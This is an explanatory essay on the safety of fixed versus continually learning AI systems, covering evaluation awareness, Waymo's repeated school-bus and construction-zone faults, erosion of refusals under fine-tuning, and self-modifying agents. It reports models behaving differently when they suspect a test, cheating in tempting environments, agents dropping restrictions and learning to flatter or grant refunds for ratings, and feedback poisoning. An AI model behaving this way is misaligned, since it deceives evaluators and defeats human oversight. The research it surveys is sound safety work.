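In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports. The institute therefore can't assume that the model took the situations at face value. But the model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it is being tested may act as it otherwise would. The percentage also doesn't show how well the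 model can tell tests from real work. Measuring that would require knowing how often the same thought occurs in ordinary use. If it also occurred in 96% of real jobs, its presence wouldn't help distinguish them from tests.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company looked for signs of test awareness using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. The tools connected that awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that treats a situation as a test might become more careful, or it might become more reckless because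 it assumes nobody can get hurt.

Experiments that change the context give more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single, rather obvious trap.

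Tests can make models look less safe than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in production. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. For example, an agent might continue despite a warning if it thinks the warning is a test of its persistence. This may explain why peralice's line had such a large effect, since it mentioned both that there was a test and that the test measured behaviour.

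Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Mythos 5's reasoning wrongly described a situation involving real people as simulated.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If a model passed all 300 safety trials but thought about being tested in 96% of them, only 12 trials would be free of that thought. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever the thought occurs but rarely has it during real work. Only those 12 trials would then be evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 22% instead of 1%. OpenAI's findings suggest that this case is too pessimistic for some models. To rule it out, a developer has to compare test results with behaviour in production,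 as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do, or vary the clues while keeping everything else the same. Running more tests of the same kind isn't enough. Fixed weights make the second approach much easier. If Fable 5.2 had been learning between runs, peralice couldn't have been sure whether the extra line or the learning had reduced the cheating.

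## Errors that a fixed model repeats across a fleet

A fault that is too rare to appear in testing can still cause errors every week in a large fleet. Suppose a company's robotaxis make 500,000 trips a week with identical software, and a fault leads to a dangerous error in one trip out of 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 300,000 clean trips to rule out a higher error rate. On the road, the error will happen about five times a week until the company installs a fix, because none of the cars learns from it.

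The total depends on how soon the company recognises the problem and how soon it can fix it. Let *q* be the chance of an error per trip, *n* the number of trips a week, *k* the number of errors it takes for the company to see a pattern, and *T* the number of weeks from then until every car has the fix. The expected number of errors is

*k* + *qnT*

If a fleet makes the same error five times a week, and the company sees the pattern after the fifth error and needs another seven weeks to fix it, the fleet makes 5 + 35 = 40 errors in total. A fleet ten times as large would reach its fifth error in about 17 hours instead of a week, but would then make 350 more during the seven weeks. To keep the total at 40, the company would have to finish the fix about five days after seeing the pattern.

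Shared errors also tend to come in clusters. An average of one error in 100,000 trips could mean a tiny risk on every trip, or it could mean that every car fails at a certain kind of road closure that comes up once in 100,000 trips. In the second case, several cars may make the same mistake at the same place within hours. Human drivers also share some weaknesses, such as poor night vision, but their habits vary more than those of cars running the same model.

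### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, provides a well-documented example. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, then drove around the bus near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA said similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

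In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo describes the change only as a new prediction method, which could mean new weights, new code or both. Either way, an update to one part of the system made an older feature dangerous, and every car with that release had the same fault.

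The fix took eight weeks from the first event that Waymo knows of:

| Stage | Dates in 2025 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First known event to the decision to issue a fix | 22 September to 30 October | 38 days |
| Decision to the start of installation, including validation | 30 October to 5 November | 6 days |
| Installation on all affected cars | 5 to 17 November | 12 days |

Meanwhile, the Austin Independent School District was using cameras on its buses to count school bus violations by Waymo cars. Its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November that there had been 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports that five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the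 district that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working. But the recordings end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The last cars got the fix three days later, so some or all of the five violations may have involved cars with the old software.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but they needed no further work because all of them already had the update. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers at encounters with school buses. Waymo refused the school district's request to stop driving during school bus hours.

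The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. A slow rollout can't explain the January incidents. The five new violations occurred over two months that included perhaps three weeks of school holidays, so the rate was a little under one per school week. That is lower than the earlier rate, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

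The August release may not have been the only cause. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any that occurred before the release must have had a different cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had identified.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The query is still open and will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The cars did not necessarily get worse, since the period after the fix may have been longer or included more driving. NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus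 Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

### When the car asks a person

At least one of the January violations involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the Waymo car drove past. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

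The title of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent's answer clearly contributed, but Waymo also chose to let the car act on a single answer.

With remote assistance, a car continues to drive itself but can ask a remote agent to help it interpret something it is unsure about. The agent may provide judgment that the fixed model did not gain from training. This can prevent many errors, but agents also make mistakes, and the number of mistakes grows with the fleet. If cars encounter 20,000 stopped buses a week, ask about 5% of them, and get wrong answers to 0.5% of those questions, they will receive five wrong answers a week. One agent's lapse needn't recur with the next, but a poor camera image or a confusing question could mislead them all. To reduce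 the risk, the company could make the car wait if either its own software or the agent detects active signals, though some cars would then wait unnecessarily.

NHTSA had asked about this weakness before the January incident. In a letter dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, it told Waymo to explain when the software or a remote agent could decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

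A car also has to detect when it needs help. If it classifies a closed road as open, that error won't trigger a request.

### Closed lanes on freeways

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more Waymo cars made similar errors on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

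According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's software failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles and updated them between 16 and 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered construction zones.

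The problem returned, with at least eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the NHTSA notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo issued another update on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In a separate incident, one of Waymo's cars had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a highway. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. It was the second such halt in California that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California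 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The remedy for closed lanes, for now, is to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

In these incidents, five cars failed on one day, seven on another and three on a third, which is the clustering one would expect from identical software. One fix may not be enough, because a car that has become better at reading ramp signs may still misread a gap between cones. Waymo's figures don't show how much the June update helped, because that depends on how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after it.

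A company can often stop a repeated error without changing the model's weights. If a remote agent notices the first car in a closed lane and marks the lane on a shared map, the software can route the others away from it within minutes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar approach by Waymo, whose cars might slow down but not stop at flooded roads. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all the affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026.

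Restrictions like these work quickly because they don't require the car to drive better, but they also reduce the service. Austin's schools wanted a total of more than eight hours a day free of Waymo cars. A pause during those hours would have prevented the violation on 12 January, whatever combination of software and human error caused it.

### Would cars that learned have done better?

Continual learning would probably not have prevented many of the school bus violations, mainly because the cars had no immediate sign that they were doing anything wrong. None of the violations led to a collision, and passing the bus shortened the trip. If driving past a stopped bus carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child, a learner that passed 24 buses would have a 99.8% chance of seeing no collision. If it were rewarded for progress and for avoiding collisions, it would learn to keep passing them.

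Other sources of feedback could have been just as misleading. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the bus, so a system that learned by imitating nearby drivers would have seen mostly bad examples. One that learned from remote agents' answers would have recorded "No" as correct.

The cameras on the buses provided more accurate feedback, but only after a delay. The school district's police reviewed the recordings and mailed violation notices to Waymo as the owner of the cars. A company could usefully train on its own recordings labelled with these notices. But the cars already had some ability to recognise school buses and stop for them. In the fault that Waymo identified, the goal of getting out of the way overrode the goal of stopping. A new example of a stopped bus might not have corrected that, and a note in the car's memory stating the law would not have either.

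Even perfect learning would have helped little if each car had learned only from its own mistakes. Suppose Waymo had 200 cars in Austin and the 19 violations were spread randomly among them. About 18 would have been the first for the car involved, so individual learning would have prevented only about one. Preventing more would have required using each car's mistakes to improve the others, as fleet retraining does.

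Sharing could save time if the feedback is good. In the school bus case, the longest stage was the 38 days from the first known event to the decision to issue a fix. A system that automatically grouped similar violations and trained on corrected examples might have shortened this considerably. Learning While Deploying, the robot system that sends out new weights in under a minute, shows that delivery could be much faster than Waymo's 12 days. But somebody would still need to recognise the violations and check that the new weights didn't make the cars worse at something else, as the August release had.

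Waymo has also worked with the Austin school district on tests to study the lights and stop arms on school buses. Engineers get many examples from these tests without having to wait for cars to break the law, and they can use the results in the next release of a fixed model.

### Waymo's safety record and the value of a shared fix

A fleet can have these failures and still have a good overall safety record. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and in December 2025 it reported 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on finding human drivers who face similar roads and conditions. Insurance data provide some support. In 2024, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the insurer Swiss Re and at Waymo reported that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over about 25 million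 miles.

But crash statistics can miss a repeated fault until someone gets hurt. Any illegal pass of a school bus could be dangerous, but 24 of them without a collision do not raise the crash rate. In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

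The school district's police compared Waymo with human drivers. They had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed school buses, and 24 of these, about 0.3%, went to Waymo. But about 98% of the people who received one violation in the first semester did not receive a second, an assistant chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This does not by itself show that people learned from the first violation, because most would be unlikely to receive two in one semester even if they had learned nothing. Waymo also receives the notices for its entire fleet, which drives much more than any one person. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

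Identical copies also have a great advantage when a fix works. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in 12 days, and any new car could start with the corrected software. A traffic ticket corrects the behaviour of at most one driver, and new drivers have to learn the rule for themselves. If Waymo eventually removes the school bus fault completely, its cars could become far more reliable around buses than people are, and remain so unless later releases bring the fault back.

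The same distribution system can spread a mistake, as it did in September 2025. A fault also causes more errors as the fleet grows. Claims Journal refers to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about four and a half times the number in the November recalls. If each car drove as much as cars in the fleet do today, a fault that occurred as often per mile as before would cause about four and a half times as many errors each week until it was fixed. Waymo would have to find and correct faults much faster to keep the total from rising.

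### Attacks and outdated knowledge

If an attacker finds a marking that makes a robot misread a sign, or wording that gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, the same trick will tend to work on every copy until the developer blocks it, so the attacker can practise on one copy and use the result on another. Even an attack that rarely succeeds can be worth repeating, because the model doesn't learn to resist it.

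The developer can still make attacks harder without retraining the model. It can filter inputs, limit repeated attempts, or suspend suspicious accounts, and one such change can protect every copy on its own servers. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer can't protect those copies this way because their owners may never install a fix. Attackers can then keep exploiting a known weakness for as long as people use that version.

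A fixed model's knowledge of dangers also becomes outdated. A household robot may keep charging a battery after the manufacturer recalls it, and a medical assistant may keep recommending a dose after doctors find it unsafe. Every copy of the model lacks the same information. Laws change too, so behaviour that was legal when testers approved a release may become illegal before the next one.

Looking up current information is usually a better remedy than retraining the model for each new fact. A developer can update one list of recalled products and make it available to every copy of the model at once. But the system has to consult the list at the right moment. If a robot's policy treats charging a familiar battery as routine, the robot may never check whether that battery has been recalled as a fire risk. The developer can have ordinary software check every battery against the list before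 charging begins, so that the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

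## What becomes less safe when models learn in use

A household robot that learned from each broken glass might stop repeating its mistakes, but within weeks it could become a robot that nobody had tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety evaluations of such a model expire, or have a "half-life", because every update can move the model further from the version that testers examined. The term is loose, since nobody has measured how quickly test results go out of date, and one bad update could invalidate them at once.

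In the Initiative's hypothetical example, a coding assistant passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known weaknesses in software. It then learns from its users for six months, including security researchers who have good reasons to discuss such weaknesses. It gets better at exploiting them, although nobody meant to teach it that, so the report on its abilities is now wrong.

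Some developers also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model that learns in use could absorb this material later. A fixed model can read the material too, but it can combine only as much as fits in its context.

Stephanie Chan's slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?* give two reasons why retesting a model after every update may not work. Current evaluations cost too much to run constantly, and a model that learns from everything it encounters could also learn from the tests, getting better at passing them without becoming safer. Testers could prevent the second problem by testing a copy and then deleting it, but they would still have to pay for the tests.

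### How an assistant could learn to refuse less

The coding assistant could also become less cautious without anyone attacking it. In the Initiative's example, users sometimes object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals who need the code for authorised testing. Most are telling the truth. If the assistant updates its weights towards whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who push back are usually legitimate and that complying pleases them, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less.

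Suppose 99% of the people who push back are legitimate. Helping one of them does 1 unit of good, while helping one of the others does 1,000 units of harm. The average value of giving in is then

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −9

so the assistant should keep refusing unless it can check who is asking. But a criminal who gets working malware is a satisfied user too. If the training signal counts each satisfied user as +1, giving in scores +1 every time. The assistant has not learned anything false about its users, since most of them really are honest. The signal simply leaves out the harm, which happens later and to somebody else, so more feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. And once people discover that pushing back works, more of those who do it will have bad intentions.

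*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that in real conversations, users tend to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, and that many of the prompts followed by praise were attempts to get around its restrictions. But fewer than 3% of responses were refusals, and people complained mostly about poor answers. A general chatbot that learns from such feedback might therefore become less likely to refuse only slowly, while an assistant for security work might change faster because borderline requests are common there.

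Approval can be a poor guide in other ways. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to favourably rate conversations in which Claude might have weakened their judgement or control over their lives, at least in the short term. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

### Training that removes refusals

The coding assistant is imaginary, but further training does remove refusals from real models. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own data. They first taught LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, to behave safely, using 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Then they fine-tuned the model on school mathematics,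 judging film reviews, or programming.

In the benign condition, the customer's data contained nothing harmful. In the poisoned condition, a tenth of it consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. The researchers then tried three standard sets of harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. These are the percentages of requests that got an unsafe answer:

| Customer's data | Training method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
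|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | ordinary | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Benign | DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned | ordinary | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Poisoned | DER | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

After ordinary training on harmless mathematics problems, the model gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the model forgot how to refuse. Training on film reviews did little damage to the model's safety until the researchers added the harmful examples.

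DER, or dark experience replay, is a form of experience replay. It stores a few hundred harmful requests *x*, together with the scores *z* that the safe model gave to each possible next word. While the network *f* learns the customer's task, training minimises

*L* = *L*<sub>user</sub> + *λ* E‖*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) − *z*‖²

The first term is the error on the customer's data. The second, scaled by *λ*, is the average squared distance between the network's current responses to the stored requests and its original ones. The model can learn mathematics freely as long as it keeps responding to harmful requests as it did before.

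This protection made the model less useful. With benign data, the protected model solved 22% of mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training. With poisoned data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. A model trained with another method, which stores no safety examples and instead keeps the network's internal responses to the customer's data close to the old ones, refused only 3% of these requests. But when the researchers raised the share of harmful examples from 10% to 20%, that model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.7% to 55.6%, while the DER model's stayed below 4%.

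These results show that erosion is possible and that a developer can largely prevent it, at least in small, older models and over one round of training. A model that learns in use would go through many rounds. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage compounds over successive rounds and that existing defences were designed for a single round. Replay also protects only the behaviour that the developer thought to store. A developer who stored refusals to write malware might not notice that the model had stopped warning people about dangerous combinations of medicines.

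### Skill without caution in robots

The closest evidence from robots is about training before release. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that need almost the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a hob. They trained Physical Intelligence's π0 model only on the safe tasks and tested it on a physical arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. They used harmless substitutes for the real dangers, including a soft mannequin in place of a baby.

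The arm completed 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In simulation, four different models got better at the dangerous tasks as they learned the safe ones. Practice at harmless chores can therefore make a robot more capable of harm without teaching it when to stop. The results don't show that the robots became less cautious, since they may not have been cautious to begin with. Testers can discover a fixed model's dangerous abilities before release, but a robot that acquired its skills at home would become dangerous there, after that testing.

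When the researchers added an equal number of examples in which the robot refused, it completed only 0.4% of the dangerous tasks and did as well as before on the safe ones. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that looked or sounded very similar. Training can therefore teach a robot caution, but people have to supply the examples of refusal.

### Agents that change themselves

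Some agents already generate their own training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested several such agents before and after they had trained themselves. One family of models learns by inventing and solving programming problems. All of its members became less safe, although their problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, and the decline was gradual in the two models the researchers tracked. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided fraudulent websites. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained itself.

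Shao and colleagues also found large changes in agents with fixed weights. A coding agent wrote itself notes on strategy over three rounds of ordinary programming work. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced what the user wanted for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to only 66.9%.

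In another test, a simulated customer-service agent stored past cases and the ratings it received. It behaved well for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety score had fallen sharply.

A system with frozen weights can therefore still learn the wrong lesson, but the operator can delete the note about refunds. If the agent had stored that lesson in its weights, the operator could restore an older copy, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned since.

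### Tay and poisoned feedback

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a system after release. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and said it would get smarter as people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and the company took it offline. Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft, blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

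It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned, though people often cite it as a model that learned to be racist. Tay would repeat what users told it to repeat, and many of its worst posts came from such requests. A fixed program with the same feature would have posted them too. Other offensive posts were not direct copies, so Tay may also have picked up material from earlier conversations. Microsoft never published enough about Tay's design to settle whether any weights changed. Tay is therefore weak evidence about continual learning, though it is good evidence that hostile users will quickly find and exploit any influence they have over a public chatbot.

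*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes on the answers, could make a model trained on that feedback give false information or insecure code to all its users. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the problem. A fixed model is also vulnerable if its developer trains each release on users' votes, but testers have a chance to catch the damage before release.

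### Three ways an agent's goals might change

An assistant that refuses less may still have the same goals. The LessWrong post on safety and alignment in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and others, gives more weight to the risk that learning could change an agent's goals. It proposes three ways this might happen, some better supported by evidence than others.

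The developer could lose control over how the model generalises. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that learns at work trains on whatever job it has, which may reward such behaviour. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. It also mentions an agent from *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

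There is good evidence that training on a job can produce unintended behaviour. Cursor's coding agent learned to issue invalid commands because the company's training data left out the resulting failures. Shao and colleagues' models became less safe while solving harmless problems. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. These results make it more plausible that a deployed agent could acquire a lasting new goal, though none of them shows this happening.

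An agent might also revise its own aims, though the argument for this is almost entirely conjecture. Suppose a developer trains an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest. Sooner or later these aims conflict, and the agent may decide that one of them matters most. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process of coming to see earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. A developer might not be able to predict whether the resulting values will be admirable or monstrous.

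A fixed model without persistent memory can work out a new principle but loses it when the session ends. An agent that learns could keep the principle and build on it. The post supports this possibility with examples from philosophy, not experiments, and acknowledges that several researchers disagree about what would prompt an agent to reflect on its goals. Such reflection could also improve an agent's values, which is one reason Anthropic encourages Claude to examine its own.

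Finally, goals could spread between copies of an agent. If the copies share a memory or receive the same updates, a bad lesson learned by one can reach the others directly. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents in artificial test environments abandoned their original restrictions when they gained by breaking them, and that this behaviour spread from agent to agent. Outside the laboratory, some chatbot personas have persuaded people to post text online that helps others call up the same persona.

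The post also draws on an argument by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen. Unlike most goals, a goal of gaining long-term influence gives an agent a reason to copy it into other agents. Such goals would therefore tend to spread more than others, and they are also among the most dangerous. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has observed this kind of selection among deployed agents.

All three risks are greater if updates can take a model arbitrarily far from the tested version and if people can't read those updates. Written notes are safer in both respects, but an agent that kept everything it had learned in ordinary files could copy itself more easily, because it wouldn't need to steal any weights.

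### Are fixed policies any safer?

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a policy is not the safe choice, because the world keeps changing and fixed policies "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", both of which carry risks. They cite a large body of research on reinforcement learning under safety constraints as evidence that adaptation can be necessary for safety. They also suggest that a learning agent could adapt to new safety laws instead of being retrained from scratch.

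A fixed policy can indeed stop being safe to use, as Michigan's sepsis model did during the pandemic. Human intervention is not always a hazard, though, and in Michigan it simply meant switching the model off. Intervention becomes dangerous when it is slow, as it was with Waymo's school bus fault.

Showing that fixed policies get worse also doesn't show that learning ones do better. Let *J* measure what people actually want from the system, and let *R* be the feedback it learns from. A small update that raises *R* changes *J* by approximately

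Δ*J* ≈ *η* ∇*J* · ∇*R*

where *η* is the size of the update, and ∇*J* and ∇*R* are the gradients of the two measures. As with old and new skills, learning helps if the dot product is positive. If it is negative, every update makes the system worse, and it gets worse faster the more eagerly it learns. A fixed model has *η* = 0, so it gains nothing from good feedback and loses nothing to bad feedback. In the rusting pendulum experiment, *R* and *J* were identical, which is the best possible case for a learner.

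Behdin and colleagues accept this limit, saying their position applies only where feedback exists and "can be trusted". How widely it applies depends on how often both conditions hold.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this over unusually long periods. A small language model tried to make 30 purchases a day in a simulated online store, for different requests. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Its score, out of 100, was its average reward on 50 tasks it never trained on.

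When the judge knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week, and in the one run that lasted a year it then stayed between 55 and 64. When the model judged its own work using the customer's comments, the score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14, and was 5 after a year, with three of the five runs at zero. Learning from its own judgement had left the model worse off than a model that never learned, which scored 14 in a separate two-week test.

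Kongsilp then tested agents in customer service, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. A separate model classified the customers' reactions and chose which conversations to train on. It generally classified the reactions correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it chose, the agent had failed and the customer, unaware of this, had sincerely thanked it. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two agents fell from 23% to 4%.

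Accurate feedback was not enough there either. When the same agent trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded, its score still fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of those conversations involved airline bookings, and its airline score rose while its scores on shop orders and telephone support fell. The experiments used small models, simulated customers and only three runs of each kind, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. A larger model might judge itself better. Still, the experiments show that a model that learns in use can get worse faster than a fixed model when its surroundings barely change.

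Commercial developers have met the same difficulty. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in public use, concludes that predicted user ratings are unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so training on ratings rewards flattery. Users seldom give one when the chatbot asks what they meant, so this training also rewards long answers over clarifying questions. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking possible answers.

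Behdin and colleagues list click-through rates as reliable feedback, but an accurate count of clicks may still be a poor measure of whether people benefit from what they click on. Their argument works well for Lyft, where a completed trip is close to what the company, the driver and the passenger all want, but badly for school buses, where an illegal pass usually has no visible consequence. They also advise companies to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. That is good advice, but it means relying on a policy that somebody has already tested and that has not been learning since.

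### Correction on the spot

Learning in use could also make some systems safer. If a robot leaves a knife at the edge of the counter, a parent can tell it not to, and a robot that learned from this might never do it again. A robot whose model stays fixed would have to rely on a note in its memory. Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL already turns users' replies and corrections into training for a personal agent while it is in use.

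A developer could use the same ability to correct values as well as habits. The LessWrong post suggests that when an agent misbehaves in an unforeseen situation, quickly retraining it might fix the problem more robustly than adding another line to its instructions. Chen and colleagues' work on a robot arm gives some reason for hope, since training on examples of refusal nearly eliminated the arm's dangerous actions. But those examples made up half of its training data, and according to the post, methods that teach skills well may not work as well for values.

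An agent that remembers its past could also explain its actions better. Investigators could ask why it took an action last month, and an honest agent could answer from its records. If the agent keeps its memories as text, monitoring software can check them for signs of trouble before the agent acts on them.

A robot that accepts corrections on the spot can learn unsafe behavior from whoever is correcting it. A six-year-old could teach it to hand over knives through the same channel a parent uses to teach it to keep them away from the edge of the counter.

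## How updates are tested, approved and regulated

With a fixed model, the developer chooses when the weights change and can test each new set before it is used. In some industries a regulator must also approve the change. If a robot instead retrained itself overnight on corrections from a six-year-old, it would be running untested weights when it picked up a knife the next morning.

### One update, step by step

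Suppose a company has 10,000 household robots in use and has trained new weights on their latest recordings. It freezes these weights before testing them, because if engineers kept adjusting the network during testing, they would release a version that the earlier tests had not covered.

Testers then repeat the old tests with both versions, including tests of skills that the update wasn't meant to change. Before seeing any results, the company sets a threshold: on every task, the candidate's success rate may be at most two percentage points below the current version's. Here are the results:

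| Task | Share of jobs | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Clearing toys | 30% | 82% | 90% |
| Loading the dishwasher | 20% | 85% | 88% |
| Putting away glasses | 10% | 98% | 94% |
| All jobs | 100% | 83.4% | 90.0% |

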